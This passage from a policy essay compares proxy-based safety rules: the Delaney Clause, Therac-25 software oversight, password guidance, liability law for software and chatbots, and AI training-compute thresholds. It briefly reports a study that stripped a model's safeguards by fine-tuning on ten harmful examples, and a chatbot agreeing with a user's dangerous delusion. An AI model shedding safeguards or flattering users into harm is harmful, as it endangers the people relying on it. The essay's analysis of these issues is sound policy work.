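| No such residues in processed food or the crops used to make it | 55% |
| A risk of at most 1 in a million from each pesticide on each crop, raw and processed together | 98% |
| A risk of at most 1 in a million, counting processed food only | 35% |

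The second policy is close to a strict application of the clause, and the third is the one the council favoured. The gap between 55% and 98% arose mainly because 45% of the risk came from foods that EPA treated as having no processed form, including meat, milk and many vegetables, which the clause did not cover. It does not show that banning carcinogens outright protects people less than allowing a tiny risk. A ban covering all food would remove the whole risk. If the policy of allowing a tiny risk had also left out those foods, it would have removed less risk than the clause.

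The third policy removed nearly all the risk while revoking only 32% of the tolerances, because ten pesticides on fifteen foods accounted for almost 80% of the risk. The council warned that its estimates were very uncertain, partly because it assumed that every residue was at the legal maximum. It told readers to look at the general pattern rather than the exact numbers.

It also found that enforcing the clause against old pesticides one at a time could increase the risk. Nine suspected carcinogens made up about 90% of fungicide sales, and farmers could generally use one in place of another. If EPA banned one, farmers might switch to a worse one.

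Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, argues that there was no paradox, because Congress had deliberately allowed the same residues in processed food as in raw food. That may explain why tomatoes and tomato paste came under different laws, but not why a new pesticide should face a stricter test than an old one. The council found no clear legal basis for that difference. The clause kept the safer product off the market, while the more dangerous one stayed in use because EPA did not act.

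### The agencies try to soften the ban

The FDA became more confident over time in estimating small risks, according to Cooper, its former chief counsel, in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*. At first it relied on these estimates in borderline cases. In 1979 a court ruled that the agency could ignore negligible amounts of a chemical migrating from packaging. In 1984 another court let it approve a dye with a cancer-causing impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests.

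In 1986 the FDA went further and approved two cosmetic dyes that did cause cancer in animals. It estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19, and argued that the law did not apply to risks below 1 in a million. The industry calculated that eating one peanut every 250 days carries a 1 in a million risk if the peanut contains the permitted amount of a natural mould toxin.

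Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". The judges saw that the ban could make people less safe. A company that could not use a dye with a cancer risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other harm, which the law would allow. But Congress had considered a more flexible rule in 1960 and rejected it. The court also refused to let the FDA redefine "induce cancer" to exclude substances with trivial risks to people.

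EPA tried a similar approach in 1988 with pesticides in processed food, including benomyl. The National Research Council had recommended allowing negligible risks, but only if the same standard covered all pesticides and all food, so EPA was adopting half of the proposal. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit rejected this too and said any change had to come from Congress. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in February 1993. Carol Browner, the new head of EPA, said the dispute was "not about health risks, but about the legal interpretation of the statute", according to *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* in the Los Angeles Times.

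### What made Congress act in 1996

Bills to allow negligible risks were already before Congress in 1991, but they did not pass. The court ruling changed the bargaining by forcing EPA to enforce the ban. In March 1996, EPA described in the Federal Register how it was identifying and revoking approvals that broke the clause. One campaign group counted 35 pesticides that were about to become illegal. Their makers now needed a new law, and environmental groups could ask for something in return.

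The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 exempted pesticide residues from the clause by no longer defining them as food additives. Instead, it required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from residues in both raw and processed food. In its accompanying report, Congress interpreted this as no more than one additional cancer per million lifetimes. This standard was close to what the council had proposed nine years earlier. The act also added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children.

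The House passed the bill 417–0, and the Senate approved it unanimously after 28 seconds of debate, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato attributes its passage partly to publicity about chemicals that disturb hormones and to the political skill of Representative Henry Waxman. The act was not simply a victory for industry, since Cato warned that its stricter standard could drive more than half of farm pesticides off the market. Turner reports that a separate bill to replace the remaining Delaney clauses with a negligible-risk standard never came to a committee vote.

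### Red No. 3

The clause still applies to additives and colours. In 1990 the FDA stopped allowing Red No. 3 in cosmetics such as lipstick because the dye had caused thyroid tumours in rats. But it left in place a 1969 approval for food and swallowed medicines, so the dye stayed legal in sweets for another 35 years.

In January 2025 the FDA granted a petition from consumer and environmental groups to revoke that approval. According to the order, published on govinfo, the tumours came from a hormonal effect specific to rats. The dye had not caused cancer in mice, gerbils, dogs or female rats, and studies in people had found no consistent effect on thyroid hormones. The FDA said the dose that did not harm rats was 210 times the most that people consume, but its printed figures (35.8 and 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day) give a ratio of about 143. It concluded that the dye met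 the ordinary safety standard for colours but had to be banned anyway "as a matter of law". The ban takes effect in January 2027 for food and a year later for medicines.

The FDA had done much the same in 2018 with several synthetic flavourings that it considered harmless in the amounts people ate. FDLI's *Food Additive Reform*, which argues for repeal, quotes the agency's complaint that the clause "precludes FDA from using its expertise". The FDA (2026) applied the clause again on November 9, to a solvent in the ink used to mark fruit and vegetables.

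### Does an absolute ban resist pressure?

The case for an absolute ban, whether on carcinogens or on an AI capability, is that it leaves officials less room to make concessions. Turner argues that the clause is as much about who decides as about cancer. Congress has already ruled out a particular risk, so regulators only have to find out whether a substance carries it. If they could allow one cancer per million people, they would have to measure risks that small and work out how different residues combine, which he doubts they can do.

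He has a point about measurement, because a tumour in a rat is harder to dispute than an estimate of risk. The National Research Council said estimates of how strongly a pesticide causes cancer could vary by orders of magnitude, depending on the assumptions. One of the two risk assessments for the cosmetic dyes came from the cosmetics industry.

However, the clause did not make the agencies act quickly. The EPA left old pesticides alone for decades, and the FDA left Red No. 3 in food long after finding that it caused cancer in rats. In both cases, outside groups had to sue or petition before the ban had any effect. The clause gave those groups a case they could win without proving that anyone was in danger. In 1996 this helped them get stricter rules for all pesticides, which the industry would otherwise have had little reason to accept.

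The ban was also vulnerable to pressure from voters. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and Congress suspended the ban before the end of the year.

### The clause and the five tests

No accident prompted the clause, and haste explains only part of what went wrong. The rush in August 1958 helped create the conflict with the pesticide law, but Congress chose the same absolute ban for colours in 1960 after hearing the objections. The proxy was reasonable at the time because few carcinogens were known and nobody could estimate the risk from small doses. The proxy became worse as tests improved. Flemming had promised to come back to Congress when that happened, but the statute didn't require anyone to do so.

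The pesticide cases meet the fourth test more clearly than anything in the chemical-safety rules, because EPA cited the clause when it refused pesticides that could have replaced more dangerous ones. The harm from banning Red No. 3 is probably much smaller, since companies can use other colours and California had already decided to ban it in food starting in 2027.

Congress fixed the pesticide rule nine years after the council's report, when a lawsuit rather than a disaster forced the change. The rules for other additives and colours have not changed in the thirty years since. The pesticide industry stood to lose dozens of products at once, whereas few companies depend on a single red dye or the ink used on fruit.

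## Did software accidents and lawsuits produce better or worse rules?

The Delaney Clause and the chemical lists put fixed measures into law. For software in medical devices, American regulators instead told manufacturers to check their programs and keep records of the checks. Most other software had few safety rules, so anyone it harmed had to rely on a contract or a lawsuit.

### Six overdoses

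Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold hospitals the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays made by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. On earlier models, mechanical and electrical safety devices prevented the strong beam from firing without the target in place. AECL left some of these devices out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Feitelson's lecture summary, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, counts 11 machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result.

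According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, no government body ever officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account, pieced together from public documents. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-ray mode by mistake and quickly changed it to electron mode. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program did not register a change made during that time, so the strong beam fired with no metal in the way. Another fault came from a counter stored in a single byte, which can hold only 256 values. On every 256th pass the counter returned to zero, and the program skipped a check on the machine's position.

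The older Therac-20 also had the Tyler fault, but its safety devices stopped the beam, and users noticed only blown fuses. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a summary of the causes, points out that the first safety analysis of the new machine left out software, although the machine relied on software for nearly all of its safety. After the second overdose, AECL blamed a switch, replaced it, and told users that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

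Correcting each fault as it came to light had not made the machine safe, because AECL had removed independent safeguards, documented the software poorly and tested mostly the complete system rather than its parts. Leveson and Turner therefore did not think the main lesson was to write better code. They also considered the coding errors unusual, since in most computer-related accidents the program does what its designers asked, but the designers overlooked a situation it would meet. A law requiring error-free code would therefore have left most of the danger in place.

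The FDA had let the Therac-25 onto the market as equivalent to earlier machines. In May 1986, three weeks after the second overdose in Tyler, the FDA declared the machine defective. AECL's first remedy was to have hospitals remove the key that operators used to go back and edit their entries, and tape over the contact underneath. The FDA found this inadequate and demanded a full plan, which went through five revisions. The final version, in July 1987, added safeguards that worked independently of the software.

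### How checking software turned into paperwork

Even before the Therac-25 accidents, FDA manufacturing rules from 1978 required device makers to validate the software they used in production by "adequate and documented testing". But those rules did not cover product design, which was where the machine had gone wrong. Congress gave the FDA authority over design in 1990, and the agency's design rules took effect in 1997, ten years after the last overdose.

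The FDA justified the new rules mainly with its recall records. It had studied software-related recalls from 1983 to 1991 and attributed more than 90% of the failures to design errors, which it found were generally caused by manufacturers not validating the software before routine production. The FDA did not write these management-based rules in haste. They required companies to validate software for its intended use, follow a written protocol and document the results, but did not prescribe a particular test, so companies were free to use better methods.

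In 2002 the FDA published guidance on how to comply. It had examined 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and traced 242 of them to software. In 192 of the 242 cases, or 79%, the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after the product went on sale. This was a good reason to check every update, but the checks made updating expensive. The same guidance told companies to match the effort to the risk. Many nevertheless produced test scripts, screenshots and signatures for low-risk programs, and this paperwork became a proxy for safe software that no legislature had chosen. They did so partly because an inspector can check documents more easily than a company's judgment.

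The FDA tried to correct this with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025), first issued as a draft in 2022. The agency reasoned that testing alone often cannot show that software is fit for its purpose, so companies should also work to prevent defects, and that the burden of validation should be no greater than the risk requires. It also noted that software changes quickly and that manufacturers had asked for a way to validate it in smaller, repeated steps. The FDA recommended using the logs that software creates automatically instead of paper records and screenshots.

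Under the guidance, a company first asks whether a failure could lead to a quality problem that endangers patients. If it could, the company writes detailed tests in advance. If it couldn't, as with a program that records staff training, a tester can try to make the program fail and write a short note of the result. IPN's *FDA's New Guidance on Computer Software Assurance* describes the aim as avoiding "over-testing and over-documentation" when the risk is low.

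This guidance covers only software used to make devices and run quality systems, so it would not have applied to the program inside the Therac-25. It is also not binding. Craven (2025), in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance*, reports that the FDA turned down several requests from industry, including one for closer alignment with similar guidances. But the FDA can replace guidance easily. When it moved its quality rules to an international standard in February 2026, it issued a new version, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), little more than four months after the last one.

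The delay is still striking because the FDA had recommended matching validation effort to risk 23 years earlier. As with animal tests for drugs, much of the burden came from what companies thought reviewers and inspectors wanted. The number of useful software upgrades the burden prevented is uncertain, since most complaints come from the companies that pay for validation.

### Password rules that no accident caused

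Password rules turned out badly even though no disaster prompted them. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted advice that became the model for workplaces around the world. It encouraged people to mix capitals, numbers and symbols in their passwords and to change them regularly. Burr had wanted to study real passwords but could not get them. He told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he had relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s and now regretted much of what he had done.

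The 2004 NIST guideline measured password strength in bits, with each extra bit doubling the guesses an attacker needs. It assigned 4 bits to the first character, 2 to each of the next seven, and up to 6 more if the password had to mix character types. An eight-character password was worth 4 + (7 × 2) = 18 bits, or 24 with mixing, so mixing should make it 2⁶ = 64 times harder to guess.

People put the capital letter first and the number last, as attackers knew, so they did not mix characters in the way the formula needed. In 2010 Matt Weir and colleagues ran guessing programs against millions of leaked passwords and found that NIST's estimates in bits were a poor guide to how well a password resisted guessing. In 2012 Patrick Kelley and colleagues compared password rules using 12,000 passwords and found that passwords with at least 16 characters and no other requirement resisted large guessing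 attacks better than eight-character passwords with compulsory symbols.

Forced password changes did little better. Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter examined old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required users to change their passwords every three months. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password could guess the next one in fewer than five tries, because many users had changed only a character or two.

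Changing passwords regularly adds little security, even when they are random. Suppose an attacker can try half of all possible passwords in a year. If the user never changes the password, the attacker has a 50% chance of finding it. If the user picks a new random one every three months, the attacker tries one eighth of the possibilities in each period, and the chance of success within the year is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41%. Changing it every day would lower the chance only to about 39%. Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot published this kind of analysis in 2015. A change can still lock out someone who has already stolen the password, but only if the thief hasn't installed another way in and can't guess the new one.

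In 2017 NIST advised organisations not to require regular password changes or particular types of character. It explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and that a predictable change gives "a false sense of security". The revised *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) turned this advice into a prohibition for organisations that follow them, though these organisations must still force a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised.

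NIST corrected its advice about seven years after the first strong evidence, but other organisations had already copied the old advice into their own rules. The White House did not order federal agencies to drop both practices until January 2022. The card industry's security standard, which shops must follow under their contracts, required new passwords every 90 days. Its 2022 edition kept that rule for accounts protected only by a password, unless the company continually assessed the security of those accounts.

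The password rules support more of the claim than the Therac-25 case does, although they were not a response to an accident. They relied on a proxy that was weak from the start and stayed in use after better evidence appeared, and rules copied from the original guideline did not change when the guideline was corrected. An organisation subject to the 90-day rule could not simply switch to long passwords that stayed the same.

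### How negligence law can take in a new method

Dickinson and Frazier, who would leave most AI harms to the courts, prefer a standard to any such rule. Under negligence law, a person who causes harm must pay if they failed to take reasonable care. A court decides what was reasonable given the risks and precautions at the time, so the duty can change without new legislation.

The best-known example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision of a federal appeals court in New York. Two tugboats had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. No statute required tugs to carry radios for receiving forecasts, and the owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply them. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged"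 in adopting a useful device.

(The decision was less of a leap than its fame suggests. The law professor Richard Epstein later pointed out that, according to the trial judge, most coastal tugs already carried radios, which the captains often bought themselves.)

Hand later put the test into symbols in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

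*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose a software check would remove a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million accident, so that *P* × *L* is $50,000. If the check costs $200,000 a year, a company may reasonably skip it. If a new tool brings the cost down to $10,000, skipping it becomes negligent, although not a word of the law has changed.

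### Why negligence seldom reached software

Software companies avoided most of this pressure through their contracts. A licence usually disclaims any promise that the program works and limits damages to the price the customer paid, and courts have often enforced such terms. In the 1990s a construction company, M.A. Mortenson, submitted a bid that was $1.95 million too low because of a bug in Timberline's bidding software. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court upheld the limit in the licence, so Mortenson could not recover its loss.

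A customer who sues for negligence instead is usually hindered by the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and no other property was damaged. The rule assumes that businesses should divide such losses in their contracts, but the contract is where the disclaimer appears.

The two defences do not always succeed. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued for more than $500 million. CrowdStrike pointed to the contract and the economic loss rule, but in May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass.

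Neither obstacle would have stopped a Therac-25 patient from suing, since the patient had a physical injury and no contract with AECL. Patients could also sue under product liability law, which may require the maker of a defective product to pay even if it took reasonable care. American courts developed this law for objects such as cars and water heaters, and have doubted whether it covers information. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers became seriously ill, though it suggested that software that failed to do its job might be different.

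Many cases also end in private settlements, as the first Therac-25 patient's lawsuit did. A settlement may compensate the victim, but courts can update a legal duty only by ruling on a case, so other companies don't learn what reasonable care required.

### When following custom becomes the defence

Liability can also discourage better methods. American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do, in contrast to Hand's approach. The Washington Supreme Court broke with this in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a case brought by a woman of 32 who had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors rarely tested patients under 40 for the disease, but the court held her doctors liable for omitting a cheap and harmless test. The state legislature passed a law the next year to restore the old approach.

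A safe harbour creates a similar defence by statute. The table compares the incentives in an invented case. A company follows a standard practice that leaves a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million accident, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. A new method would cost $300,000 a year and halve the chance of an accident. The amounts in the table are the company's average yearly costs, including any damages it has to pay.

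| Legal position | Keep the standard practice | Adopt the new method |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays for all harm | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Negligence, and the court knows about the new method | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Safe harbour, and the new method is an addition | $0 | $300,000 |
| Safe harbour, and the new method replaces the standard practice | $0 | $800,000 |

The new method costs $300,000 and saves the public $500,000, so the company should adopt it. The company has a reason to do so in the first two rows, but not in the last two. In the last row, it would also lose its legal protection by adopting the safer method. In their 2008 article *Torts and Innovation*, Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argued more generally that courts' reliance on custom favours conventional technology, because a company that departs from custom takes a legal risk that its competitors avoid.

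Leveson and Turner similarly worried that companies may limit their safety work because they think following a software standard satisfies their legal and moral duties. A company may even prefer not to study a danger, since the study could become evidence of what it knew.

This is a reason to make safe harbours conditional, but not necessarily to avoid them. In 2018, Ohio gave companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably followed a recognised framework. When the publisher revises a framework, companies generally have one year to catch up. They therefore can't rely on an old edition forever, but they can still rely on a current edition that is weak. For example, the card industry's standard, which Ohio recognises in combination with another framework, still contained the 90-day password rule when the law passed.

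### Europe makes software a product

The European Union has removed several of these obstacles by statute. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product-liability directive and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, whether or not the software is part of a physical object. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer cannot exclude or limit its liability to that person by contract.

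A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including a product's ability to keep learning after its release. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume a defect or causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the company can rebut the presumption. The company must also disclose relevant evidence when a claim is plausible, which helps claimants because AI companies hold most of the facts about their own systems.

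The provision most relevant to lock-in is the defence based on the state of knowledge. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under the 1985 directive, that time was when the product went into circulation. The new directive also counts the period during which the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by being able to send updates.

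Suppose a company releases an AI system in 2027, and researchers publish a way to find a dangerous fault in 2029. If the company can still update the system, it will struggle to use the defence for an injury in 2030. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A fixed test from 2027 would not put pressure on the company to act on the 2029 research. However, the directive does not require every company to match the best product, because it does not treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists.

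Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that resulted from compliance with legal requirements. If a law made a company use a method that later turned out to be dangerous, an injured person could not recover damages from the company under the directive. Liability can therefore make up for a rule that sets too low a minimum, but it helps less when a rule requires a bad design.

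The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. A company whose business stops because of a bad update cannot claim compensation under it, so the main effect of the economic loss rule remains. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. Member states may keep or introduce laws that deny companies the state-of-knowledge defence, but new ones must be limited to particular types of product.

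EU institutions have already had to correct the new directive once. Its original version applied to products placed on the market after 9 December, while the old directive continued to apply to those placed before 9 December, so neither covered products placed on the market that day. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May. The European Commission must report on how the new directive is working by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that, but nothing obliges the EU to act on the reports.

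EU member states also have to write the directive into national law. Germany's new law covers apps and AI from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The EU once planned a separate law on fault-based liability for AI, but the Commission dropped it in 2025. In October, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring it back (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

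### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts are deciding case by case whether software counts as a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* began after a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024. He had become attached to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional companions. His mother sued the company for product liability and negligence, among other claims. The company asked the court to dismiss the product-liability claims, arguing that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

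In May 2025 the federal trial court let most of the case continue. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The design claims included the mother's complaints that the app did not confirm users' ages and that its designers gave the characters human mannerisms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) finds the same focus on design in lawsuits over social media addiction. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

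The distinction between design and content works well for a missing age check. It is harder to apply to a chatbot's words, because they come from the way the company built and trained it. If a company trains a model to agree with its users, and the model then agrees with a user's dangerous delusion, the harm arises from both the design choice and the content of the reply. Google argued in May 2026 that the changing nature of chatbot output makes it an unsuitable target for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

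*Garcia* left the broader legal questions open, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The ruling decided only whether the claims could continue if the mother's allegations were true. The trial court refused to let the defendants appeal early, as the National Law Review notes, and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary, Goldman suggests that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, or that such lawsuits may eventually overwhelm the AI industry.

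Other cases may produce clearer answers. A California court is coordinating lawsuits over ChatGPT, though the defence firm Arnold & Porter stresses in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) that coordination does not address their merits. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Legislators may also answer part of the question. Plaintiffs now cite California's law on companion chatbots alongside defective design, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

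Some plaintiffs are avoiding the product question. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states can win on that charge by showing that the company misled the public, without the court having to decide what would make a chatbot safer. But a company that loses such a case could comply by changing its advertising.

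## How well does training compute track the risk of an AI model?

Lawsuits like those over chatbots usually begin after somebody has come to harm. Legislators who want AI companies to look for dangers earlier have to decide which models to cover, and most have settled on training compute. For a language model, engineers usually estimate it as

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

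### Where the thresholds came from

AI companies were among the first to suggest a compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) cites proposals from OpenAI and Microsoft in May 2023. Microsoft wrote that such a threshold might be "the best option on offer today". President Biden's executive order on AI set the first compute threshold that October, and the European Union, California and New York followed.

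| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce "systemic risk" and report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Public transparency reports and incident reports; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force |
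| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Published safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Takes effect in 2027 |

The EU only presumes that a model above its compute threshold is risky. The developer can dispute this, and the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as risky. In California, every developer of a model above the state's threshold must publish a transparency report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

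No AI accident prompted these thresholds, so if compute turns out to be a poor measure of risk, panic after a disaster cannot be the reason. This counts against the simple version of the claim. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 did cause alarm, and Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, says the new systems caught the federal government off guard. But governments were reacting to what AI could do, and they adopted a measure that companies and researchers had already proposed.

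### The case for counting operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Pistillo and colleagues add that compute is objective, essential to training, and verifiable afterwards. Training a leading model also costs millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold leaves out universities and most startups. Lennart Heim, one of those colleagues, made a similar case with Leonie Koessler in 2024.

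Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that critics overlook what would replace the threshold. Regulators could run safety tests on every new model, but only large companies could afford them. Regulators could also count a model's users, but only after its release. The research group Epoch AI counted at least 324 models trained with more than 10²³ operations in 2025, and 33 trained with more than 10²⁵. If thorough tests cost $1 million per model, testing the 324 models would cost $324 million, while testing only the 33 would cost $33 million.

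Transformer also doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret training run and lie to the government about it. That is plausible for a large American company, but nobody independent checks the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the existing rules rely on developers' own reports.

These arguments support using compute as an entry test, which decides which models get a closer look. All four rules in the table use it that way. A limit on what anyone may build is much stricter. For example, some researchers have proposed chips that would stop working once a training run reached a fixed number of operations. If a large model turns out to be harmless, an entry test will have required some testing and paperwork from its developer, whereas a limit would have prevented the model from being built. Compute therefore has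 to measure danger far more accurately to justify a limit than to justify an entry test.

An entry test implies only that models above the threshold are more worth examining than those below it. Critics sometimes confuse it with a limit. Ball, for example, writes that keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ would amount to calling any model above it inherently dangerous, which would be true if the threshold were a limit.

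### How closely does compute follow ability?

The best statistical evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compares the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times more compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

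Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but only 32% of the differences across all 809 models. The first figure is weaker support for thresholds than it seems, because it comes from breaking down the scores of the top models at the start and end of the period. The compute behind the top model had grown almost 5,000-fold by then, which outweighed every other factor. This growth explains why the best models improved, but it doesn't show whether compute can rank models released at the same time.

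The spread within a single company is more informative when ranking models. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for release date, a company's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got about 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. By comparison, the European and Californian thresholds differ by only a factor of ten.

Even at the frontier, the ranking has become less reliable since their data end. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that reviewers did not find it much better than smaller rivals.

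According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the AI researcher Sara Hooker goes further, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is neither stable nor always in the same direction. The data from Mertens and colleagues support only part of this, since more compute does predict higher scores on average. But those scores measure ability, and a model's risk also depends on who uses it and for what.

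Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, argue that risk depends more on how a model is used than on its size, just as a large pickup truck driven carefully at 10 miles per hour is less dangerous than small cars that teenagers drive at 90. They would look at how well a model's training data suit its intended use. This would help with a medical model trained only on data from American patients, but it would help little with a general-purpose model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the developer doesn't intend that use. The executive order took context into account in one way, by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences such as DNA.

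### Getting the same ability from less training

Developers can train a model to a given level of ability with less compute in several ways. The most general is algorithmic progress, which usually means any improvement in training methods or data that makes each computing operation more useful. In a study by Mertens and colleagues, the compute that major developers needed for a low score on the study's test fell 50-fold in about two years.

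As Leicht noted, a threshold based on training also misses the computation a model does while answering, which engineers call inference. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Ansari's *Beyond Training* suggests that a model that reasons longer or tries repeatedly might need only 10²⁴ training operations to do a task that would require 10²⁶ for a model that answers at once. If a model finds a working way into a computer system on 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Repeated attempts help most when the model can check its own answers, as a hacker usually can.

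Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. At that ratio, a developer could distil a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 3 × 10²⁴. The reduction is probably smaller for today's best models, and someone still has to train the larger model. New York's legislature addressed distillation by including distilled models that cost over $5 million in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025.

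Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, can change its risk for very little money. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have counted a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That rule would have covered major upgrades, but Qi's fine-tuning was far too small to qualify.

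### How fast does a threshold drift?

Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ training operations today, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of *r* every year. After *t* years it takes

10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ.

The usual figure for *r* is 3, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. At that rate, training a model to have the ability takes 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, operations after three years. A model with the ability could then be well below the EU's threshold.

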